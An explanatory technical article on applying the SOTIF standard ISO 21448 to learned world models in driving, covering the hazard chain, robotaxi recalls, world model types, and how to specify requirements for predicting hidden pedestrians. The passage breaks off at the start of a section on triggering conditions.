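# Applying the SOTIF automotive safety standard (ISO 21448) to learned world models

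## What SOTIF requires and what a learned world model does

ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), is an international standard on dangers that road vehicles cause even when nothing in them has broken. The current edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers emergency braking and similar systems, as well as driving automation from simple assistance to fully driverless cars. It explicitly includes functions that use machine learning. One such function is a learned world model, a neural network that predicts how a vehicle's surroundings will change, given the present situation and an action the vehicle might take. Developers use world models to plan manoeuvres and to train and test driving software.

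The SOTIF method is to find the scenarios in which a function is dangerous, correct or restrict the function, and argue that few dangerous scenarios remain undiscovered. How well this works for a world model depends on what the standard requires and on what the model does in the vehicle or test laboratory.

### A crash without a broken part

On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving unit, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. The robotaxi had slowed and steered right because its software predicted that the other car would pull forward, but the other car stopped (Claims Journal, 2025). Nobody was hurt, and Zoox recalled 270 vehicles.

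*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which Zoox filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists the driving software as the only component, with no failed sensor, brake or computer. When the robotaxi was travelling above 40 mph (64 km/h) and another vehicle edged out of a driveway towards its lane and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would continue into the lane. The robotaxi then planned its path around a movement that did not happen, and could not respond in time.

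An older standard, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, which concerns the danger that arises when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Examples include a sensor that short-circuits and a coding error that makes software depart from its specification. According to ISO (2022), ISO 26262 assumes the intended functionality is safe and deals with deviations from it, while ISO 21448 deals with cases in which the vehicle does what its developers built it to do, but that is not safe enough.

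Such a weakness is a functional insufficiency. The specification may be incomplete, for example because it omits an uncommon road sign. Or the technology may fall short of an adequate specification, for example because a sensor has a limited range or an algorithm misclassifies its input.

The line between faults and insufficiencies is less sharp than the two standards make it look. ISO itself concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, and separates them mainly because they call for different countermeasures. The Zoox filing mentions no departure from a specification, which is why the crash reads as a SOTIF case, but the filing is also too brief to rule out a plain programming error. For AI components the distinction has practical weight. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on failure analysis for AI-enabled driving, argues that ISO 26262 covers their insufficiencies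 poorly, whereas SOTIF has them explicitly in scope. (ISO has since added a separate specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.)

Work on the SOTIF standard began in 2016. ISO published a forerunner under the same title on 9 January 2019, as a publicly available specification (PAS), and replaced it with the first full edition in June 2022. That edition extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, reworked the definitions to clarify the hazard model, and added a clause on the period after release. ISO is now preparing a second edition, which was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

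### The hazard model

The standard describes how an accident happens as a chain of five links. It starts with a triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that makes the system react. This condition activates a functional insufficiency. If the insufficiency is in one element, such as the prediction software, that element produces a wrong output. Alone or combined with wrong outputs from other elements, this output contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. The hazardous behaviour leads to harm only if somebody can get hurt in the situation and nobody gains sufficient control in time.

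In Las Vegas, the triggering condition was a car that crept out and stopped while the robotaxi was travelling at more than 40 mph. The insufficiency was the overconfident prediction. The hazardous behaviour was driving along a path that made sense only if the other car kept moving. The situation in which harm could follow was the presence of that car, stationary and too close to avoid. The crash damaged both cars but caused no harm as the standard defines it, because the standard uses ISO 26262's definition, which covers only injury to people and damage to their health.

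*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) distinguishes two easily confused frequencies in the chain: how often a triggering condition occurs, and how often the vehicle is in a situation where the resulting hazard can lead to harm. In one of ISO's examples, an automated emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever makes the sign look like a vehicle. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on a separate condition, such as another car following close behind.

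Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, give a longer example, in which an automated vehicle follows a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The vehicle's sensors can observe the truck's load only to a limited extent, so the vehicle does not increase its distance. This omission is already hazardous behaviour, though it endangers nobody until the ice begins to slide. The developers also specified a poor evasive manoeuvre, which is a second insufficiency, so if the plates fall, the vehicle either cuts into the path of a car in the next lane or starts to swerve. For anyone counting risks, the example shows that doing nothing can be the hazardous behaviour and that the same injury, here from a collision with the ice, can result from more than one chain of events.

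Putze and colleagues found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", the central term of the SOTIF model. Its meaning cannot be inferred from the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency, because they all refer back to it. Putze and colleagues propose starting from harm, so that a hazard is a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour is behaviour that can lead to a hazard. In practice, developers have to decide for themselves what counts as hazardous, for instance by setting how hard and how long a vehicle may brake without cause.

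The model also has a branch for misuse. If a driver falls asleep while using a highway assistant that requires supervision, and the monitoring camera misses it, the camera has its own functional insufficiency and triggering condition. The sleeping driver did not cause the steering error but can no longer correct it. This branch matters less for a vehicle without a driver, although passengers can still misuse the vehicle, for example by unbuckling their seat belts.

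### Four areas of scenarios

SOTIF sorts scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. Area 1 holds the known safe scenarios, area 2 the known hazardous ones, area 3 the unknown hazardous ones and area 4 the unknown safe ones. Most of the work concerns areas 2 and 3. Discovering a hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and a successful correction moves it to area 1. For Zoox, the car creeping out of the driveway presumably moved from area 3 to area 2 on 8 April 2025, and to area 1 with the software update about a week later, provided that the update works.

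Papers describe the goal of SOTIF differently. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), a study of a trajectory planner, describes it as reducing the number of hazardous scenarios. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes it as minimising the area in which unknown hazardous scenarios could appear. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* says developers must reduce the probability that unknown scenarios cause hazardous behaviour until that probability meets an acceptable criterion.

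The last version is closest to what developers need for a safety argument. A thousand strange scenarios that each occur once in a century may contribute less risk than one that occurs every morning, so the number of scenarios alone is a poor measure of risk. Area 3 does not have to be empty. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises the method as reducing the unknown hazardous scenarios until unreasonable risk is absent. Developers can evaluate the risk of a known scenario directly, but for unknown scenarios they have to rely on statistics from testing.

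### The cycle of activities

Clauses 5 to 13 of the standard turn this into a sequence of activities, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out roughly as follows.

| Clause | Activity | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specify and design the function | A description of the function, its architecture and its known limits |
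| 6 | Identify and evaluate hazards | The hazardous behaviours that matter, with acceptance criteria |
| 7 | Look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions | A decision on whether the function can be safe enough as it stands |
| 8 | Modify the function | An improved or restricted function, which goes back to Clause 5 |
| 9 | Plan verification and validation | Test methods and validation targets |
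| 10 | Evaluate known scenarios | Evidence on area 2 |
| 11 | Evaluate unknown scenarios | Evidence on area 3 |
| 12 | Review the whole argument | A recommendation on release |
| 13 | Monitor the function in operation | Field data and a process for resolving problems |

Under Clause 6, developers coarsely assess whether people can generally control each hazard and whether it can injure anyone. They drop a behaviour from the analysis if every hazard it leads to is generally controllable or harmless. Unneeded emergency braking stays in the analysis because a driver behind cannot always avoid a collision, which can injure people.

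For each hazard that stays in the analysis, the developers set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk that the vehicle must not exceed. The criterion does not depend on any test method, so Clause 9 translates it into validation targets, such as a given number of hours of driving without the hazardous behaviour. These targets are meant to bound the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures. The standard also requires that no known scenario expose particular road users to unreasonable risk, so a low average risk is not sufficient on its own.

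Zoox's response to its crash followed a similar course, although the recall filing does not mention SOTIF. The company stopped all driverless operation on the day of the crash. Simulation and analysis showed that the error occurred only above 40 mph. Two days after the crash, Zoox resumed service in areas with lower speed limits and kept its vehicles off the faster Las Vegas routes, which is a functional restriction in the sense of Clause 8. It identified the cause on 11 April, verified new software on 15 April and installed it on the fleet over the next two days. Zoox discovered the error through a collision on a public road, whereas Clauses 7 and 11 are meant to uncover such errors beforehand.

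The cycle leaves developers much freedom. Putze and colleagues note that the binding "shall" statements appear only in the short list of objectives that opens each clause, and that Clauses 6, 7 and 9 never require anyone to quantify risk. Two manufacturers could both comply with the standard but produce evidence of very different strength.

### What a world model computes

The most precise definition for safety purposes comes from a survey of October 2026. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, start from the fact that a vehicle never has access to the true state of the road. It has only a history $h_t$, made up of the observations $o$ that its sensors have recorded up to time $t$ and the actions $a$ it has taken before then. The model compresses this history into an internal state:

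$$z_t = e_\theta(h_t)$$

Here $e_\theta$ is the encoder and $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training has set. From this state and a candidate action $a_t$, the model then produces a probability distribution over what comes next:

$$(z_{t+1},\, y) \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid z_t, a_t)$$

Here $y$ is everything the model predicts besides the next state: the next observation, a reward, a safety cost, and a signal for events such as the end of a trip or a constraint violation. Many models leave some of these out. Feeding the predicted state back into the model with another action gives the state after that, and a chain of such steps is called a rollout. The model can run several rollouts from the same starting point, for example one where the vehicle brakes and one where it swerves, and compare where they end.

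The definition doesn't guarantee that $z_t$ contains the information safety requires. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines whether an action is safe. An internal state can also become outdated.

Something similar happened in San Francisco on 23 March 2023, when a driverless Cruise car hit the back of an articulated city bus. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the system at first perceived both sections of the bus. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus braked. The software kept estimating that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow, so the car started to brake too late. Neither this filing nor the Zoox one describes the predictor's architecture, so the two crashes are evidence about prediction errors in general, not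 about world models in particular.

Definitions of "world model" differ in how much they include. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Wang and Yang, 2025) gives a formula in which the model takes past camera images and laser scans (lidar) and returns both the next scene and the vehicle's own next trajectory, so the action is an output rather than an input. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. Under its definition, a network that generates believable future video qualifies only if it also captures how the future changes with the robot's actions. The stricter definition is more useful here because a driving system that has to choose between braking and swerving needs to know what each choice would lead to.

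### Latent, video and occupancy models

World models also differ in what they predict. Wang and colleagues distinguish five overlapping families, three of which come up most often in driving.

Latent models predict within their compact internal state. MILE, a driving model trained in the CARLA simulator, is built around a recurrent network and takes in camera images, a segmented view from above and the vehicle's actions. The categories overlap, and Feng and colleagues list MILE among bird's-eye-view generators because it can also turn its internal state into a map of the scene. Predicting in a compact state is fast, but the state consists of unlabeled numbers, and information about a hazard may be lost in compression or hard to find.

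Video-generating models predict the images that the cameras would record. GAIA-2, from the British company Wayve, generates driving video from images, actions and text. It uses a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. An engineer can watch the video and judge it, which is an advantage over a latent state. But video can look right even when its physics or cause and effect is wrong.

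Occupancy models divide the space around the vehicle into small cells and predict which will be occupied. OccWorld forecasts three-dimensional occupancy for driving. The output shows where the vehicle could go without hitting anything, and a planner can check a path against it. However, its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of object detection, and rare or hidden objects may never enter the grid.

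A latent model that made the same error as in the Zoox scene would represent it as a set of numbers from which a planner infers that the lane is about to be blocked. A video model would show the car rolling forward, and an occupancy model would mark the cells in front of the robotaxi as occupied. A reviewer could compare the video or occupancy output with a recording of the actual event, but not the latent model's numbers.

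Wang and colleagues add two families of models. The first predicts only what a task needs, such as the value of a move in a game. The second is a hybrid that produces predictions and actions in one network. In a hybrid, predicting is hard to separate from deciding, which complicates an analysis that assigns insufficiencies to elements.

### Three uses of a world model

The same world model can affect a vehicle's safety in very different ways, depending on its use. Wang and colleagues distinguish three uses, and each connects to the SOTIF chain at a different point.

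When a vehicle plans with a world model, the model runs during the drive. A planner proposes sequences of actions, the model predicts the outcome of each, and the planner picks the sequence with the best predicted outcome. An error in the model is therefore an insufficiency of an element in the vehicle, and a triggering condition can activate it on the road. The planner also affects which errors matter, because it queries the model about some futures far more than others and tends to favour actions for which the model's predictions are too optimistic.

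Developers can also train a driving policy, the network that chooses the vehicle's actions, on imagined rollouts from the world model. The policy may not use the world model after training, so the vehicle does not need to carry it, but the policy can retain the world model's mistakes. If pedestrians in the imagined traffic always stopped at the kerb, the policy might drive as if real pedestrians did too. An engineer who searches the vehicle for the insufficiency will find it in the policy, although it originated in the world model.

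The remaining use is evaluation, in which the world model simulates traffic for another driving system, generates test situations or ranks the system's behaviour. Because it issues no commands to a real vehicle, its errors cause no crash directly, but they can lead developers to place a hazardous scenario in area 1, among the scenarios they believe to be safe. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of such a test depends on whether the world model is sufficiently independent of the system under test and whether its simulated conditions cover the domain in which the system will operate.

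### What shrinking area 3 takes for granted

The claim that area 3 has become small enough rests on five assumptions. The standard does not list them together, but its cycle of activities relies on each one.

Triggering conditions can be named. Clause 7 asks developers to identify the conditions under which a function becomes dangerous, and this presupposes that such conditions have descriptions that an engineer can write down. Putze and colleagues make the assumption explicit when they turn the hazard model into mathematics. With $T$ for a triggering condition, $B$ for a hazardous behaviour, $E$ for a hazardous event (a hazard that meets a situation in which it can cause harm) and $H$ for the harm, they bound the probability of harm by a sum over all known combinations:

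$$P(H) \le \sum_{T,B,E} P(T)\,P(B \mid T)\,P(E \mid B,T)\,P(H \mid E,B,T)$$

The bound holds provided the harm arises only through combinations that somebody has already identified. The sum does not include any chain missing from the list.

Testing relies on the assumption that similar scenarios produce similar behaviour. No test programme can include every position, speed and angle of every vehicle, so each test has to represent the untested scenarios close to it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes an example from Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, and a Waymo car wrongly predicted the pickup's motion and made contact with it. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. These two encounters were nearly identical, but the assumption also covers scenarios that merely resemble each other.

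Developers collect evidence in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads, and the safety argument requires that the function behave in these tests as it would in service. Zoox relied on this assumption when it used simulation to establish that its prediction error occurred only above 40 mph, and when it sent vehicles back onto slower roads two days after the crash.

Clause 11 of ISO 21448 calls for evidence about scenarios that nobody has described, usually statistical evidence. The worked example in the standard's annex, which Betschinske and colleagues take as their baseline, treats hazardous behaviours as events in a Poisson process. This assumes that the expected number of events is proportional to the amount of driving, that one event does not make another more or less likely, and that two events almost never coincide. If these assumptions hold, a long enough period of driving without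 an event puts an upper limit on the rate.

Every modification under Clause 8 sends the function back to Clause 5, and every update after release changes a product the developers have already tested. Test results from an earlier version support the argument for a later one only to the extent that the behaviour they recorded has stayed the same.

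## Specifying what the world model must do

Under Clause 5 of ISO 21448, developers specify the function, and in every later step they compare the vehicle's behaviour with that specification. A world model learns from recordings of traffic, so nobody writes down in advance what it should predict in each situation. The standard mentions machine learning but gives little guidance on this problem.

### Machine learning in ISO 21448

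In the introduction to the standard, ISO lists reasons why a fault-free system can behave dangerously. It may misperceive its surroundings, lack robustness when sensor inputs or environments vary, or make decisions that lead to behaviour people do not expect. ISO adds that these factors are particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning. An overview table assigns causes of hazardous events to different standards and lists only ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms.

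The more detailed guidance is in Annex D.2, titled "Implications for Machine Learning" (Simkin, 2023, *AI and Functional Safety*). The standard's 2019 forerunner had an annex with a narrower title, "Implications for off-line training" (ISO, 2019). In off-line training, developers train the model before installing it, and it does not continue learning in the vehicle. Annex D is informative, so its guidance is not binding.

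Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) note in *Introducing The ML FMEA* that part of Annex D.2 calls for an analysis of the off-line training process, and that ISO 21448 expects developers to look for insufficiencies in the specification of the machine learning and in its measurement data. They object that neither ISO 21448 nor the related standards prescribe techniques for doing so.

One proposal is to borrow a method from manufacturing, process failure mode and effects analysis. The proposal divides training into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the finished model. For each step, a team lists what could go wrong and rates how severe each failure would be, how often it would occur and how hard it would be to detect. The team multiplies the three ratings and tackles the failures with the highest scores first. One possible failure in the first step is requesting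 too little data, which for a world model amounts to a gap in the specification. If nobody requests recordings of pedestrians who disappear behind parked vehicles, the model may never learn that they can reappear.

### How five documents divide the work

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) goes further than Annex D.2. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI elements in vehicles and includes a method for deriving safety requirements for those elements, but leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards. ISO concedes that AI applications vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, so each project has to build its own safety argument. In March 2026, ISO abandoned a proposal for a second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, which would have covered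 general requirements.

ISO 26262 still applies to faults in the hardware and software that run the model. Developers rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability. Together, these ratings give an integrity level from A to D, or "QM" (quality management), which means that no integrity level applies. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating QM as proof that a component is harmless. Its example is a hands-off motorway driving assistant that wrongly becomes available on a similar road next to the motorway. The paper rates the event 2 for severity, exposure and controllability, which gives QM. But the SOTIF screening does not consider exposure, and developers must still assess the residual risk because severity and controllability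 are both above zero. A world model with a QM rating would need the same scrutiny.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083:2025) covers the complete automated driving system at levels 3 and 4. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over, while a level 4 system doesn't need one within its operational design domain. The specification exempts systems and elements already in development before its publication in April 2025, and this exemption probably covers many world models now in use.

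The fifth document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or ISO/IEC TR 5469, is a technical report for all industries.

| Document | Subject | What it asks of a learned world model |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Hardware and software that run the model as designed |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies | No unreasonable risk from its predictions when nothing is broken |
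| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements in vehicles | Safety requirements, suitable data, tests and an assurance argument for the model |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4 | Evidence that fits into the safety case for the whole system |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in any industry | A classification by use and by how far existing standards can apply |

The classification in TR 5469 shows that ISO/PAS 8800 covers world models used for planning much more thoroughly than those used only for training or testing. A world model that helps to plan manoeuvres belongs to usage level A1, for AI that works inside a safety-relevant system and can make automated decisions. One that only helps to train a driving policy fits level B1, for AI that developers use to create a function that makes such decisions. One that only tests another system probably fits B2, which covers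 development tools where no automated decision-making is possible. ISO/PAS 8800 corresponds to levels A1, A2 and C, but not to B1 or B2. It also excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle from its scope and offers no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. Developers may still consult it where no better guidance exists, and one clause deals with confidence in development tools.

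### A pedestrian behind a van

An invented example makes the problem of specification concrete. A car is travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, towards a parked van. A pedestrian walks behind the van and disappears from view. The car's world model predicts three seconds ahead, and a planner uses the predictions to decide whether to slow down. After a decision to brake, 0.3 seconds pass before the car decelerates at 6 m/s². The stopping distance is

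$$d_{\text{stop}} = 11.1 \times 0.3 + \frac{11.1^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 3.3 + 10.3 = 13.6 \text{ m}$$

Stopping takes about 2.15 seconds, so a three-second prediction covers the whole manoeuvre. Above 58 km/h, the prediction would end before the car had stopped.

If the pedestrian steps out when the car is 10 m away and the car starts to react only then, it will reach the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. If it had slowed to 33 km/h beforehand, it could have stopped in time. The planner therefore needs a prediction about somebody the sensors cannot currently see.

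Wang and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case that doesn't require any part to be broken. A robot's internal state loses the location of a hidden obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. A delay in execution then leaves too little time to stop.

### Why a correct prediction is hard to specify

A pedestrian behind a van may step into the road, wait or turn back. All three are possible when the car has to decide, but a recording contains only the one that happened. No model could therefore meet a requirement that it "shall predict the pedestrian's movement correctly". ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists the lack of an advance specification among the problems of verifying AI, and ISO/IEC observes that developers of machine-learning functions rely less on specifications and more on data.

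In place of a written specification, training uses a loss function, a formula that scores predictions against recordings. Its form determines which predictions score well. Suppose that two in every hundred pedestrians who disappear behind a van step 3 m into the road within three seconds, while the others stay where they are. A model that outputs a single position and minimises the average squared error will predict the mean, 6 cm from the van, where no pedestrian ends up. The planner then receives a prediction that the road is empty.

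A model that outputs probabilities can represent both futures. A common loss for such a model is the average negative log-likelihood:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid z_i, a_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded sequences and $y_i$ is what followed in sequence $i$. This loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real ones, so it penalises a model that ignores the pedestrian, but only slightly. If the model puts the probability of stepping out at 0.1% instead of the true 2%, its average loss on these scenes rises from 0.098 to 0.139. If such scenes make up one in 10,000 sequences, the loss over the whole dataset rises by about 0.000004, which an engineer watching the training curve would not notice. ISO/IEC warns more generally that learning can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions.

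Developers could instead require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that pedestrians step out in about 2% of the scenes for which the model predicts 2%. Each scene has only one outcome, so developers can only check calibration over groups of scenes, and the result depends on which groups they choose. Suppose one in seven hidden pedestrians is a child, and that children step out in 8% of cases and adults in 1%. A model that predicts 2% for everyone is then perfectly calibrated overall, but underestimates the probability that a child steps out by a factor of four. Someone has to decide to check children as a separate group, and no list of such groups is ever complete.

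ISO 21448 accounts for gaps in a specification, including ones the developers do not know about, but it separates them from limits of the technology. For a world model, the two are hard to tell apart. If the model underestimates how often children step into the road, the cause may be a dataset with too few children or a network that cannot distinguish them from adults. The first problem requires more data, and the second requires a different model or better sensors.

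### Sense, plan and act

ISO 21448 uses a sense-plan-act model of a driving system. Clause 7 treats planning algorithms separately from sensors and actuators, and Clause 10 calls for verifying sensing, planning and actuation separately before verifying the integrated system.

This division suits a modular system. In the van example, the perception software detects a pedestrian, a tracker keeps a record of the pedestrian while the van blocks the view, a predictor estimates where the pedestrian may go, and a planner chooses a speed. If the car fails to slow down, engineers can inspect the signals between these modules. They may find that the tracker deleted the record, or that the planner ignored a correct prediction.

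A world model is harder to place because its encoder infers the current state, which resembles sensing, while its rollouts are used to compare actions, which is part of planning. Wang and colleagues offer a finer division into six stages. The model gathers data, maintains an internal state and memory, and predicts possible futures. The system then chooses a plan, carries it out and learns from the result. One network may perform several of these functions. The division is useful for SOTIF because it separates losing the pedestrian from memory from wrongly predicting that the pedestrian will stay put, and these errors have different remedies.

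When one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, there may be no intermediate signal to inspect, so engineers can know that the car did not slow down without knowing why. The hazard model in ISO 21448 still applies, because it allows for insufficiencies at the vehicle level. But most of the element-level evidence under Clause 10 is no longer available, so the safety argument has to rely more on integrated tests.

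Developers can restore some visibility by adding an output that shows, for instance, which areas the network expects to be occupied. This output can show that the network contains information about the pedestrian, but not that the braking decision depends on it. To test that, engineers would have to alter the information and see whether the decision changes.

### Prediction error and safe driving

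A low average prediction error is not enough to show that a car will drive safely. In a hypothetical example, two models predict the positions of 1,000 hidden pedestrians, 20 of whom step 3 m into the road. Model A misplaces every pedestrian by 0.5 m. Model B misplaces the 980 who stay behind the van by 0.3 m, and predicts that the other 20 will stay there too, an error of 3 m each. Model B's average error is 0.35 m, almost 30% lower than Model A's. But if an error of half a metre does not affect the decision to slow down, a planner using Model A will slow for all 20 pedestrians who step out, while a planner using Model B will not slow for any of them.

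Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a decision relevant to safety, such as which action the planner selects or which candidate it ranks as safest. Their test compares a reference model $M$ with another model $M'$:

$$\mathrm{DCE}(M, M') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } G_M = G_{M'} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$G_M$ stands for the safety-relevant relations between the available plans according to model $M$, such as which plans are feasible and which is safest. If the reference is what actually happened and the relation is whether to slow down, the score is 1 for Model B in 20 of the 1,000 cases and for Model A in none.

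The test needs a trustworthy reference, and it still returns 0 if both models miss the same pedestrian. It also gives a harmless change in ranking the same score as a fatal one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a universal safety metric and want developers to report its score with the planner, the time horizon and the actual outcome.

There is little empirical evidence on the link between prediction and consequence. Wang and colleagues assembled 163 works on world-model safety and neighbouring subjects, and list the scarcity of studies that follow the complete chain from one to the other as one of the collection's main limitations. They do cite MuZero, which plans with a learned model without reconstructing its observations. It shows that a model can support good decisions without predicting everything accurately, but its success at its tasks is not evidence about rare hazards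 on a road. In the case behind the Zoox recall, by contrast, a confident wrong prediction did lead to a collision, but a single crash cannot show how often such errors are harmless.

A developer therefore cannot convert a published accuracy score into a collision rate. Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence: the model, planning, executed behaviour and sustained operation. They warn that success at one level does not imply success at the next. For SOTIF, prediction error helps locate a weakness, but a claim about vehicle safety needs closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what it observes next.

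### From the acceptable risk to a requirement

For their motorway assistant, Abbaspour and colleagues start from a SOTIF requirement that the vehicle use diverse sensing to confirm that it is inside its operational design domain. Following ISO/PAS 8800, they derive nine measurable requirements for the AI from it. One is that accuracy must fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by up to 5 m. Another is that the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if its confidence falls below 0.80. The developers then estimate the remaining risk from tests and compare it with a target, for example one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements.

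The example is a proof of concept, and its numbers are hard to reconcile. One requirement is that at least 99% of classifications are correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another is that the system computes its confidence at least five times a second. If each computation counts as a classification, ten hours contain at least 180,000 of them, and 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors or more. Even one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 km at a motorway speed of 100 km/h. To meet the target, no more than one in a thousand such errors may lead to an undesired event, a condition that Abbaspour and colleagues leave to validation.

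Starting from the acceptable risk avoids some of this trouble. For the van example, the developers might accept at most one collision per 10 million km with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a vehicle. Suppose that once in every 10,000 km, a pedestrian whom the car has already seen disappears and then steps out so close that only slowing down beforehand will prevent a collision. This gives 1,000 such encounters in 10 million km, and the car may fail in one of them. If the developers reserve half of this allowance for the sensors, planner and brakes, the limit for failures caused by the world model is

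$$p \le \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{10^{-7}}{10^{-4}} = 5 \times 10^{-4}$$

or one in 2,000 encounters. All these figures are invented, and the frequency of encounters would be difficult to measure in practice. But the calculation links the requirement to a vehicle-level risk, which an average prediction error cannot do.

Whether a prediction error counts as a failure depends on the planner. Suppose the planner slows down whenever the predicted probability that someone will step out from behind a van is at least 1%. If the true probability is 2%, a prediction of 1.5% makes no difference, but a prediction of 0.5% could be fatal because the planner would not slow down. The requirement must also hold for the actions the planner considers. A model might be accurate for the steady driving in its training data but underestimate the risk of a late swerve around the van, and the planner would then tend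 to choose the swerve.

### How long to remember a hidden person

The planner can only respond to a hidden pedestrian if the model keeps the pedestrian in its internal state. Suppose the car last sees the pedestrian when it is 40 m from the point where they could step out. At 40 km/h, it reaches the last point at which it can stop after

$$\frac{40 - 13.6}{11.1} \approx 2.4 \text{ s}$$

This is the shortest useful memory, but the memory should last longer because braking after that point still reduces the impact speed. The car takes 3.6 seconds to cover the full 40 m.

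A cautious car needs a longer memory. If it approaches at 20 km/h, the same 40 m take 7.2 seconds. A model that drops hidden pedestrians after four seconds would be adequate at the higher speed, but would lose the pedestrian more than 17 m before the van at the lower one. The planner might then accelerate because the road appears to be clear. For a last sighting at distance $D$ and a lowest approach speed $v_{\min}$, the memory $T$ must satisfy

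$$T \ge \frac{D}{v_{\min}}$$

The formula gives no finite time if the car stops in a queue beside the van. The requirement should therefore be defined by events: the model shall retain a hidden person until the car has passed the space or the sensors show that it is empty. The 7.2 seconds then serve as a minimum duration for tests. This requirement is separate from the three-second prediction, which concerns how far ahead the model predicts, not how long it retains what it has observed.

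Retaining the last known position is not enough either. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s could be almost 11 m away after 7.2 seconds, so the model has to spread its estimate over a growing area. When a Cruise car hit a bus in San Francisco, its software had retained the hidden front section of the bus but was using an outdated estimate of how that section was moving. The model must also rule out pedestrians in places the sensors have shown to be empty. Otherwise it will cause unneeded braking, which SOTIF treats as a hazard in its own right.

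Wang and colleagues list three kinds of evidence as the minimum for errors of state and memory: probes of the internal state, recall of hazards, and interventions. In the van example, engineers could check at each moment whether they can recover the pedestrian's presence from the internal state, then remove that information and see whether the planner still slows down.

### Requirements for training and testing

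If the world model only trains a driving policy, it is not in the car, so the limit of one failure in 2,000 encounters applies directly to the policy, or to whatever else in the car keeps track of hidden pedestrians. The world model instead needs requirements on the experience it generates. Hidden pedestrians should step out at least as often as real ones do, after both short and long waits, and from positions consistent with where they disappeared. If the world model loses track of people after four seconds, nobody in the imagined traffic steps out after a longer wait, and the policy learns that slowing down for someone hidden that long brings no benefit. The policy also needs its own memory, because a policy that receives only the current camera image cannot learn to react to a hidden pedestrian, even from a perfect world model.

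When a world model is used to test a driving system, the central requirement is a limit on how often an unsafe system appears safe. Suppose the system actually fails in 10 of 10,000 encounters, but the world model leaves out a fifth of the pedestrians who should step out. If the omissions are unrelated to the failures, the test will show about eight failures. If the missing pedestrians are mainly those who wait longest before stepping out, and the system handles those pedestrians worst, the test may show none. Developers therefore need to limit omissions for each kind of encounter as well as overall.

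The memory requirement is also stricter in testing. A planner's world model can correct itself when a real pedestrian reappears, but in a simulation, a pedestrian the world model loses no longer exists. The simulated pedestrian has to persist until the car under test has passed the van, even if the car stops and waits. The simulation's world model should also be independent of the one the car uses to plan. If they are the same, the simulation and the planner can lose the pedestrian at the same moment, and the car will pass the test by driving through a space that both wrongly represent as empty.

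## Finding the conditions that trigger bad predictions

Under Clause 7 of ISO 21448, developers look for insufficiencies in a function and for the conditions on the road that would expose them. An analyst usually works backwards from a hazardous behaviour to the insufficiencies that could produce it, and then to the triggering conditions for each one.

In the example of the parked van, the hazardous behaviour is that the car does not slow down. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) analyses a similar case. There, the functional insufficiency is that the vehicle cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do. This results from a gap in the specification, which left hidden areas out of the world model. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area, and one remedy is to require that the training data contain labelled hidden areas.

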